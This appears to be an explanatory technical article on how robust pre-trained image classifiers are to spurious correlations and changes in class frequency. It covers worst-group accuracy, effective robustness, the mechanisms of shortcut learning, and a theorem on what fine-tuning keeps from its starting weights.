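# Robustness of pre-trained models to spurious correlations and changes in class frequency

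## What are these failures, and how is robustness to them measured?

Robustness to distribution shift is a model's ability to stay accurate when the data it receives in use is distributed differently from its training data. Some shifts introduce things the training data never contained. Others only rearrange what was already there. For example, a feature that accompanied a label stops doing so, or a rare class becomes common. A model can then make many more errors even though each individual input looks like something from the training set. Spurious correlations and changes in class frequency are the two standard cases of this second kind. Both are now studied in pre-trained models in particular, because developers commonly take a model already trained on a very large general dataset and adapt it to their task.

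The reference distribution is the one the task's training data come from, and the shifted distribution is a different one on which the model is tested or used. Much of the literature calls these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies tumours on tissue slides from one hospital but performs poorly on slides from another.

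### Spurious correlation and label shift

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example of a spurious correlation. If photographs of cows usually include pasture and photographs of camels usually include sand, a classifier can label most of its training images correctly from the ground alone, and it will then mistake other animals on grass for cows. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label in both the reference distribution and the shifted one. The grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the label only in the reference distribution. Classifiers learn spurious features even when they don't need them. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks easy enough that one would expect a model to succeed using the core features, but models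 still failed.

In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is usually one that looks causal but isn't. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) collects definitions from machine-learning papers and finds that many are based on generalisation instead. Under these definitions, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the test data, or if it loses its predictive power under a shift. A non-causal cue can then be harmless. For example, grass is a good sign of a cow on a farm where the cows never leave the pasture.

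Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Here x is the input and y the label. The most likely label for a given input can still change, because p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) · p(y). For example, suppose a pattern on a scan is twenty times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. At a clinic where 1 patient in 100 is sick, a patient whose scan shows the pattern has about a 17% probability of being sick (odds of 20 to 99). At a clinic where 1 in 5 is sick, the probability is about 83% (odds of 20 to 4). A model that has learned the first clinic's class frequencies will miss many sick patients at the second.

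Both are forms of dataset bias, a pattern in the reference data that does not hold after the shift. The strength of the bias is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, or how unequal the class frequencies are. A counterexample is a training example that breaks the pattern, such as a cow on a beach.

### Adapting a pre-trained model

Pre-training means training a model on a large and varied dataset, such as ImageNet (labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals) or LAION-5B (images paired with text from the web), before adapting it to a narrower task. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the task's data.

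The most common form of adaptation is full fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on the task's data. A linear probe leaves the pre-trained model frozen and trains only a new last layer on top of its features. Some developers train a linear probe first, so that full fine-tuning starts with a last layer that already fits the task. A zero-shot classifier uses none of the task's data. For example, CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, can classify pictures given only a written description of each class. It therefore cannot have learned the correlations specific to the task's training set, though it may have learned others from its own training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues focus on full fine-tuning because it typically performs better than linear probes and zero-shot classifiers on the reference distribution. They add that starting full fine-tuning from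 a linear probe or a zero-shot classifier sometimes works better than full fine-tuning alone.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define an in-support shift as one in which any input from the shifted distribution could also reasonably have come from the reference distribution. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell cats from dogs on a reference distribution in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Reversing these proportions is an in-support shift, because the reference distribution already includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A classifier that relies on the setting will do badly under this shift.

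If all the reference photographs instead show daytime scenes and the shifted ones show night, reweighting the reference photographs cannot produce the shifted ones. This is an out-of-support shift, meaning that at least some shifted inputs could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution, so the model has to extrapolate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training helps with the night photographs but does little for the earlier example of rearranged cats and dogs.

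Both definitions need the word "reasonably". Few images have a probability of exactly zero, so a strict reading would make nearly every shift in-support. Natural shifts also mix the two kinds of examples. In a shift from photographs to sketches, some sketches are realistic enough to pass for photographs but most are not, so researchers must sort the shifted examples before they can study either kind. Label shift is in-support if every class occurs in the reference data.

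### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Without collecting a shifted dataset, researchers can measure how much spurious correlations harm a model. They divide the test examples into groups, usually by the combination of label and spurious feature, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy.

The work mostly uses two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. The groups that matter are those where the background doesn't match, such as waterbirds on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the usual task is to say whether the person is blond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that answers "not blond" for every man is therefore correct for about 98% of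 the men but wrong for every blond man, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even though its average accuracy may be high.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, use a set-up that makes the link between groups and shifts explicit. Their reference distribution is 90% majority examples (the setting matches the label) and 10% minority examples, and their shifted distribution is half and half. Then

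reference accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

shifted accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose one model has 98% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority. It scores 94.2% on the reference test and 79% after the shift. A second model, with 96% on the majority and 70% on the minority, scores 93.4% on the reference test and 83% after the shift. Someone choosing by reference accuracy would pick the first model, although it is four percentage points worse after the shift and ten points worse on the minority.

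Both datasets remain in use. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits. However, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that such benchmarks pose one narrow task and require the groups and the spurious feature to be known in advance. In practice, the harmful correlation may be one that nobody has labelled.

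### Why accuracy under shift misleads

Where a shifted test set does exist, ranking models by their accuracy on it can confuse robustness with general competence at the task, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. It would be odd to call the second model more robust, since its higher shifted accuracy reflects its general competence.

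Robustness is especially easy to confuse with general accuracy in pre-trained models, because pre-training tends to raise accuracy on both reference and shifted data. A fine-tuned model that beats a model trained from scratch on shifted data may just be a better classifier overall. To test whether pre-training protects against the shift itself, we need to know how well a model trained from scratch would do on the shifted data if it had the same reference accuracy.

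For many shifts, a model's accuracy under the shift can be predicted from its reference accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points fell close to a straight line. Classical theory gave little reason to expect this, because it only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some distance between the distributions, which allows a wide range of outcomes. Changing the architecture, the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line and rarely off it. The line usually lies below the diagonal, which means that models lose accuracy under the shift.

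Miller and colleagues transform the axes before fitting a line, because accuracy is limited to between 0 and 100% and a straight line in raw percentages would eventually leave that range. They use the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, and increases without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The table gives the R² of the linear fit on this scale for several of their shifts. An R² of 1 would mean that reference accuracy determines shifted accuracy exactly.

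| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection made by the same procedure | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, likewise a fresh collection | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs of animals, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs of animals, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
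| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with uniform Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

A small mathematical model suggests where such lines come from. Let the two classes be round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the centres by α, add a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The probit of the shifted accuracy comes out as

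(α/γ) × the probit of the reference accuracy + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is of order 1/√d and nearly vanishes. Every linear classifier then lies close to one line of slope α/γ. This argument assumes that θ is independent of Δ, which holds if the training data carry no information about the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pre-training data might carry such information, so a pre-trained model could lie above the line. In their experiments, fine-tuned models were higher on the same line as models trained from scratch for the satellite images and the CIFAR-10 reproductions, but followed a different line for the camera-trap photographs.

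### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the line into a yardstick. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has under the shift beyond what its reference accuracy would lead one to expect. In the form that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, the expectation comes from models trained from scratch. One evaluates a set of such models on both distributions, converts the accuracies to probits, and fits a slope a and an intercept b by least squares. For any other model,

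predicted shifted accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

where Φ turns a probit back into an accuracy.

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A fine-tuned model has a reference accuracy of 84.1%, which is a probit of 1.0. Its predicted probit under the shift is therefore 0.5, which is an accuracy of 69.1%. If the model scores 75% under the shift, its effective robustness is about 5.9 percentage points.

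A second model has a reference accuracy of 93.3% and scores 80% under the shift. Its reference probit is 1.5, so its predicted accuracy is Φ(1.0) = 84.1% and its effective robustness is about −4.1 points, even though its shifted accuracy is five points higher than the first model's. The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness because it varies with reference accuracy even among models with the same effective robustness. Of two models that lie exactly on this line, one with a reference accuracy of 84.1% loses 15 points and one at 93.3% loses about 9.

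Effective robustness tends to be small in practice. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2, the notable positive outliers had all been trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Three that they single out had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. A fourth network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

A model with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using, since a technique can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in a given model. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models trained adversarially (on images altered to fool the model) averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but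 −8.5 points of relative robustness. On average, they did better on the shifted test than other models with the same standard accuracy, but worse than they would have done without adversarial training.

### When the yardstick fails

Effective robustness is a distance from a fitted line, so it means little where the points do not lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues found a poor fit on Camelyon17, a dataset of breast-cancer tissue in which the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% under the shift. A pre-trained model that scored 80% would be neither unusually robust nor unusually fragile by that standard. Effective robustness on the camera-trap data should also be read with caution, because the baseline, which is fitted to models trained from scratch, has an R² of only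 0.536. Cohen-Wang and colleagues study only shifts on which the linear fit is strong, and they check the fit in each experiment.

The linear relation between reference and shifted accuracy holds less well under spurious correlations than under most other shifts. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several datasets, including Waterbirds, and plotted majority accuracy against minority accuracy. The points lay close to a crescent-shaped curve, both for pre-trained models and for models trained from scratch. In some regions of the curve, higher majority accuracy consistently went with lower minority accuracy. Controlled experiments showed that the curve bends more as the spurious correlation in the training data grows stronger. To the extent that the bend remains after probit scaling, a straight-line fit will make some models look more robust than others purely because of where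 they lie on the curve. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features together are enough to make reference and shifted accuracy negatively correlated.

In 2025, criticism went further and questioned what a good linear fit means. If models gained much of their reference accuracy from spurious features, relying on those features should lower their accuracy under a shift, and the linear fit should fail. Because the fit so often holds, some researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fit often results from pooling the shifted examples. Its method records which shifted examples each of many models gets right, then searches for a subset on which higher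 reference accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. On a shifted test set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between reference and shifted accuracy across models was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, describing the same work, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

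To check that the negative correlations were not just a product of the search, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one set of models and tested them on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The search was less successful on a task that goes from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, where a subset of 8% of the images reached a correlation of only −0.33, and the effect had gone by the time the subset covered 60%. The subsets therefore seem to be real features of the data. Their cause is less clear. The X-ray subset contains somewhat more patients with a particular class of pleural finding (68% against 61%), but this is only weak evidence. Whatever the cause, an effective robustness near zero on a pooled test set could hide a gain on one large set of patients and a loss on another.

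Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under those conditions. In the conference version, they audit the leading datasets and find that most still show this correlation. If this is right, a shift qualifies for measuring effective robustness largely because it is a poor test of spurious correlation, and a study that includes only shifts with a strong linear fit excludes some of the cases it most needs.

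The objection is weaker when the experimenter adds the spurious feature, because the shift then certainly tests for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with coloured tints and still found a strong linear fit, but their baseline was a single architecture measured at successive stages of training, and accuracy may well rise on all the data together as training proceeds. For CelebA, they plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy instead of using a separate shifted test set, with models trained from scratch as the baseline. Effective robustness then measures how far a model's worst-group accuracy exceeds what its average accuracy would predict. This version still requires the baseline models to follow a consistent trend, and it also requires group labels.

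## Why does biased training data cause errors on familiar kinds of input?

A classifier learns from its training data how much weight to give each piece of evidence about an input. If the shift changes what some of that evidence indicates about the label, the learned weights give wrong answers, even for inputs that could have come from the training set.

### One formula for both biases

Suppose an input has a core feature c and a spurious feature s, and a classifier must choose between class 1 and class 0. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 are p(c, s | 1) · p(1) divided by p(c, s | 0) · p(0). If c and s are independent given the class, then p(c, s | y) = p(c | y) · p(s | y), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

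log-odds of class 1 = ln [p(c|1) / p(c|0)] + ln [p(s|1) / p(s|0)] + ln [p(1) / p(0)]

The terms are the core evidence, the spurious evidence and the log ratio of the class frequencies. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a spurious shift as a change in p(s|y) while p(c|y) stays the same, so only the spurious evidence changes. Label shift changes only the log ratio of the class frequencies. In both cases, a classifier that has learned the sum for the reference distribution still uses the old value of the term that changed, which is no longer correct.

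Independence given the class means that, once we know the animal is a cat, the setting gives no further information about its shape. The condition would fail if, for example, long-haired cats stayed indoors and short-haired cats roamed outside. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls features that satisfy it "complementary", because they share no redundant information beyond the label and the environment. Without this independence, the evidence from c and s no longer splits into two separate terms.

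Trained networks can come close to computing such a sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares a network's scores on whole Waterbirds images with its scores on the bird alone and on the background alone. The bird and background scores add up to roughly the score for the whole image.

### When following the setting is the best rule

In the earlier example, cats and dogs are equally common, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. Suppose a model reads the animal's shape correctly in 80% of photographs. Shape then contributes ln (0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds, and the setting contributes ln (0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20. The setting therefore outweighs the shape when they indicate different animals.

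Counting photographs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 training photographs, 130 show an outdoor animal whose shape the model classifies as a cat's. Only 40 are cats, and the other 90 are dogs whose shape the model has misclassified. "Dog" is therefore the better guess, and the best classifier for the reference distribution always predicts from the setting. The table gives the accuracy of this rule and of two rules that predict from shape, as the link between animal and setting changes.

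| Rule | Setting matches in 90% (reference) | Link vanishes (50%) | Link reverses (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the setting | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Follow shape, read correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow shape, read correctly 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |

More data from the same distribution would not help, because following the setting really is the most accurate rule there.

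Some benchmarks create this situation on purpose. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes one called ColorMNIST, in which the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that colour predicts it more often. On the training distribution, a model that relies on colour is therefore more accurate than one that relies on shape.

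Now suppose the model reads shape correctly 95% of the time. Shape then contributes ln 19, about 2.94, which exceeds the 2.20 from the setting. An outdoor animal that looks like a cat now has odds of 19 to 9 of being one, a probability of about 68%. The setting still affects the best classifier's confidence, but its answer always follows shape, so it scores 95% in all three columns.

Many real tasks resemble this second case. For example, a bird's appearance is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird. Nagarajan and colleagues found that models fail on such tasks too, so when a model relies on the background enough to change its answers, the cause must be how networks learn.

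### How gradient descent picks up the setting

Nagarajan and colleagues studied linear classifiers and identified two mechanisms behind these failures. Statistical skew depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, and geometric skew depends on how hard the majority and the counterexamples are to fit.

The simplest case of statistical skew has four kinds of example. Let shape be +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and setting be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. The classifier computes a × shape + b × setting, with both weights starting at zero. All the examples have the same loss at first, so the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of feature × label. That average is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for setting, so after one step setting has 80% as much weight as shape.

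Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradients shrink as the model fits the examples more confidently. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues use, the average loss is

e^(−a) × (0.9 e^(−b) + 0.1 e^b).

The best b is ½ ln 9 (about 1.10), half the log-odds of the setting, whatever the value of a. The weight b therefore settles near 1.10, while a grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. The ratio b/a is about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and about 0.08 after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar bound for a broader class of tasks: if the spurious feature agrees with the label in a proportion p of examples, its relative influence falls at least as fast as a multiple of ln (p/(1−p)) / ln t.

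In this four-point example, the remaining weight on the setting causes no errors because a stays larger than b. Errors can appear when the evidence from shape is weak in a photograph, or when the spurious feature is more pronounced after the shift than in training.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Repetition adds no new images, so the examples are as hard to separate as before. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on a balanced set, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

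Geometric skew persists no matter how long the model trains. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss can, under some conditions, approach the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples using core features requires larger weights. They suspect, but have not shown, that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

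A classifier has two ways to fit a biased training set. It can use core features for every example, which takes weights of some size W_all. Or it can use the spurious feature for the majority and needs core weights only for the few counterexamples, which takes a much smaller size, W_min. The second way usually needs smaller weights overall, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the spurious feature even though it could do without it. For a spurious feature that takes the values +1 and −1, and with r = W_min / W_all, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

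1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious feature ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. If r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The lower bound is informative only when r is below a quarter, which requires the counterexamples to be much easier to fit than the whole dataset.

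As this argument predicts, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the stronger a correlation was in training, the more accuracy a maximum-margin classifier of handwritten digits lost when the correlation was reversed. They also gave most photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and a minority a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When every test photograph was greenish, a ResNet (a standard image network) lost roughly 20% or more of its accuracy. They attribute the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, so training data with no visible correlation can still cause these errors.

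### Features that are easy to extract

The four-point example gave shape and setting the same scale. If we multiply the setting's values by 10, its contribution to the output initially grows 100 times as fast, because the factor of 10 applies once in the gradient and again in the output. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's "availability", which is how easily a model can extract it, from its predictivity, which is how often it gives the correct label.

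They generated data from two hidden features and varied the predictivity and scale of each one separately. Because the features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of both, so they measured how much more a network relied on the more available feature than the optimal classifier did. Linear networks showed little excess reliance, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the other feature only 85%, networks over-relied on the less predictive feature if its scale was 64 times larger.

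In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues used images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and found that a ResNet relied more on the larger shape. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and strengthened the link between background and label. Accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again.

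They also derived an approximate rule for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Under this rule, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger α × μ, where α is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class means from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its scale is about 1.5 times as large. This figure is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes little variation within classes and replaces the network's kernel with a quadratic approximation. Availability may also depend on the weights that training starts from, which is one way pre-training could change what a model learns.

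### Features that are common

A feature can also be easy to learn because it is common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The model's output then splits into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the error in each shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the model learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

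For a linear network, Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues when the data form clusters, such as indoor cats or outdoor cats. Suppose that the centres of the clusters are perpendicular vectors of length 1, that cluster k contains a share π_k of the data, and that the average variance within clusters is V. Then

learning speed of cluster k's direction = V + π_k

size of its weight after training = π_k / (V + π_k).

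Suppose indoor cats make up 45% of the data and outdoor cats 5%, with V = 0.1. The speeds are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the indoor cats almost four times as fast as that of the outdoor cats. The weights converge to 0.82 and 0.33, so the common cluster still has more influence after training. If V were only 0.001, the final weights would be nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. Variation within clusters therefore makes the difference last. Lim and colleagues criticise earlier analyses, including that of Hermann and colleagues, for assuming that this variation is small.

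Some debiasing methods penalise large outputs so that training does not approach the maximum-margin classifier. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those that a squared-error loss would give, and squared error also favours the common clusters. Limiting the margin therefore removes one cause of shortcut learning but not the bias towards common clusters.

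The theory covers only linear networks and idealised, perpendicular clusters. Real clusters are not perpendicular when, for example, outdoor cats and outdoor dogs share a background. A cluster that is learned faster early in training also does not always have more influence on the final model, because a larger cluster centre raises the eigenvalue but can reduce the final weight.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine frequency with feature strength in a single condition. If a share α of the examples follows the spurious correlation, and the spurious and core features have strengths β_s and β_c, a wide network learns the spurious feature first when

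β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the average that equaled 0.8 in the first step of gradient descent above. For the model to learn the spurious feature first, that feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.9, and more than five times as strong at α = 0.6. When this condition holds, the expected output for counterexamples is on the wrong side of the decision boundary early in training. The theorem covers only this early period, so it does not show whether the model later recovers.

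LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, describe a case where recovery comes too late. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input agrees with the label in a majority of examples. A two-layer ReLU network learns this third input exponentially fast because it is much easier to use. Once the majority examples have large margins, their gradients shrink and learning slows. By the time the network would have learned the correct rule without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the counterexamples, where the third input disagrees with the label.

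Memorisation cannot explain this result, because every training step uses fresh examples. However, the proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule but doesn't forget the spurious feature.

### Large models and memorised counterexamples

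An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. It can memorise counterexamples by fitting each one using details peculiar to it, such as noise in the image. Once it has, no training errors remain to push it towards the core feature.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested how network size affects worst-group error when the training loss is weighted so that every group counts equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 26.6% and the best overparameterised one 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

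The example of cats and dogs suggests why. When the groups are weighted equally, the setting no longer predicts the animal, so a small model does best by following shape, even if it reads shape correctly only 80% of the time. But once a model can fit every example, the weights no longer affect what it learns. In the linear case that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, the solution is the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. The result then depends on how much the model must memorise, and following the setting requires less memorisation. Out of 1,000 photographs, the model must memorise the 100 counterexamples if it follows the setting, but the 200 whose shape it misreads if it follows shape.

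Sagawa and colleagues show that memorising more examples requires larger weights. In their linear setting, the squared size of the weights grows with the number of counterexamples if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. They prove that an overparameterised model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong when the majority is large enough and the core feature is noisy enough. In their simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when all groups had the same number of examples, so increasing model size is harmful only when the data is biased.

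This explanation holds only if the core feature is noisy. If the model reads shape correctly 95% of the time, it has to memorise only 50 photographs when it follows shape, compared with 100 when it follows the setting. A preference for less memorisation would favour shape, so any remaining reliance on the setting would have to come from the other mechanisms.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) describes a cause that does not need memorisation. The paper studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature, apart from noise. Given enough data and no penalty on large weights, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. With a penalty, the model also uses the spurious feature, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the penalty. For example, suppose both features have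 variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the label equals the core feature exactly. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are about 0.81 on the core feature and 0.14 on the spurious one.

Developers have reason to use such a penalty because it often lowers error on reference data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under their assumptions, the penalty with the lowest reference error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on reference data therefore tends to leave the model with some of this reliance. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with a penalty even when its developer has set none, so it may still rely on the spurious feature.

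### When only the class frequencies change

Now suppose that the setting plays no role and that one class is rare, with 1 example for every 4 of the common class. After the shift, it has 4 examples for every 1 of the other class. A model trained on the reference distribution adds ln (1/4) to the log-odds of that class, when it should now add ln 4. The log-odds are therefore too low by ln 16, about 2.77.

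If a photograph's content favours the rare class by 2 to 1, the model combines this with the old class frequencies, gets odds of 2 to 4, and chooses the common class. Before the shift, this choice was correct for two out of three such photographs. After the shift, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the formerly rare class, so the same choice is wrong for eight out of nine.

The error only changes answers where the evidence is weak. The trained model chooses the rare class only when the content favours it by more than 4 to 1. After the shift, it should choose that class unless the content favours the other by more than 4 to 1. Photographs between these limits get the wrong answer more often than not. A model that reads shape correctly 95% of the time has evidence of 19 to 1 for every photograph, so none of its answers are affected. With 75% accuracy, the evidence is only 3 to 1, so the best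 classifier for the reference distribution always chooses the class that is common there. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 20% after the shift, although shape alone would give 75% both before and after.

Class imbalance can also bias a classifier when shape determines the class. Most classifiers include a constant term, which acts like a spurious feature that always indicates the common class. If that class makes up 80% of the data, the constant settles at half of ln 4, by the same calculation as in the four-point example.

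Label shift moves the log-odds by the same amount for every photograph, so anyone who knows the new class frequencies can correct it by adding a constant. Reversing the link between animal and setting moves the log-odds by ln 81, about 4.39, towards "cat" for outdoor photographs and towards "dog" for indoor ones, so no single constant can correct both.

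## Why might pre-training matter only for inputs the training data do not cover?

Full fine-tuning and training from scratch can minimise the same loss on the same data, but they start from different weights. Pre-training therefore affects the final model only if some part of those starting weights remains after training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out exactly which part remains in logistic regression, a linear classifier simple enough to analyse completely. Their theorem is the theoretical basis for the claim that pre-training helps with new kinds of input but does little about dataset bias.

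### The theorem

A logistic regression model has a vector of weights w. For an input x, its log-odds of the label +1 (as against −1) are w·x. Training minimises the logistic loss, summed over the reference examples:

L(w) = Σ ln (1 + e^(−y w·x)).

The theorem has two conditions. All the training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the input space, which means that some features never vary in the reference data. If every photograph shows a daytime scene, for example, a coordinate that records darkness is always zero. The loss must also reach a minimum at some finite weights. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

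final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W,

where w* lies in W and depends only on the reference data. The perpendicular part adds nothing to w·x when x is in W, so every start leads to the same predictions there. It can change the predictions for inputs that lie partly outside W.

### The proof

The gradient of the loss is

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

Each term is a number times a training input, so the gradient lies in W. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient at every step and therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to W. (In their appendix, Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave out the minus sign and then add the gradient instead of subtracting it, so the two slips cancel.)

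It remains to show that the part inside W always ends at the same point. The curvature of the loss in a direction a is

Σ (x·a)² / (2 + e^(w·x) + e^(−w·x)).

This is zero only if a is perpendicular to every training input. No direction in W is perpendicular to all of them, because they span W. The loss is therefore strictly convex on W and has at most one minimiser there. One exists because projecting any minimiser of the loss onto W leaves every w·x, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

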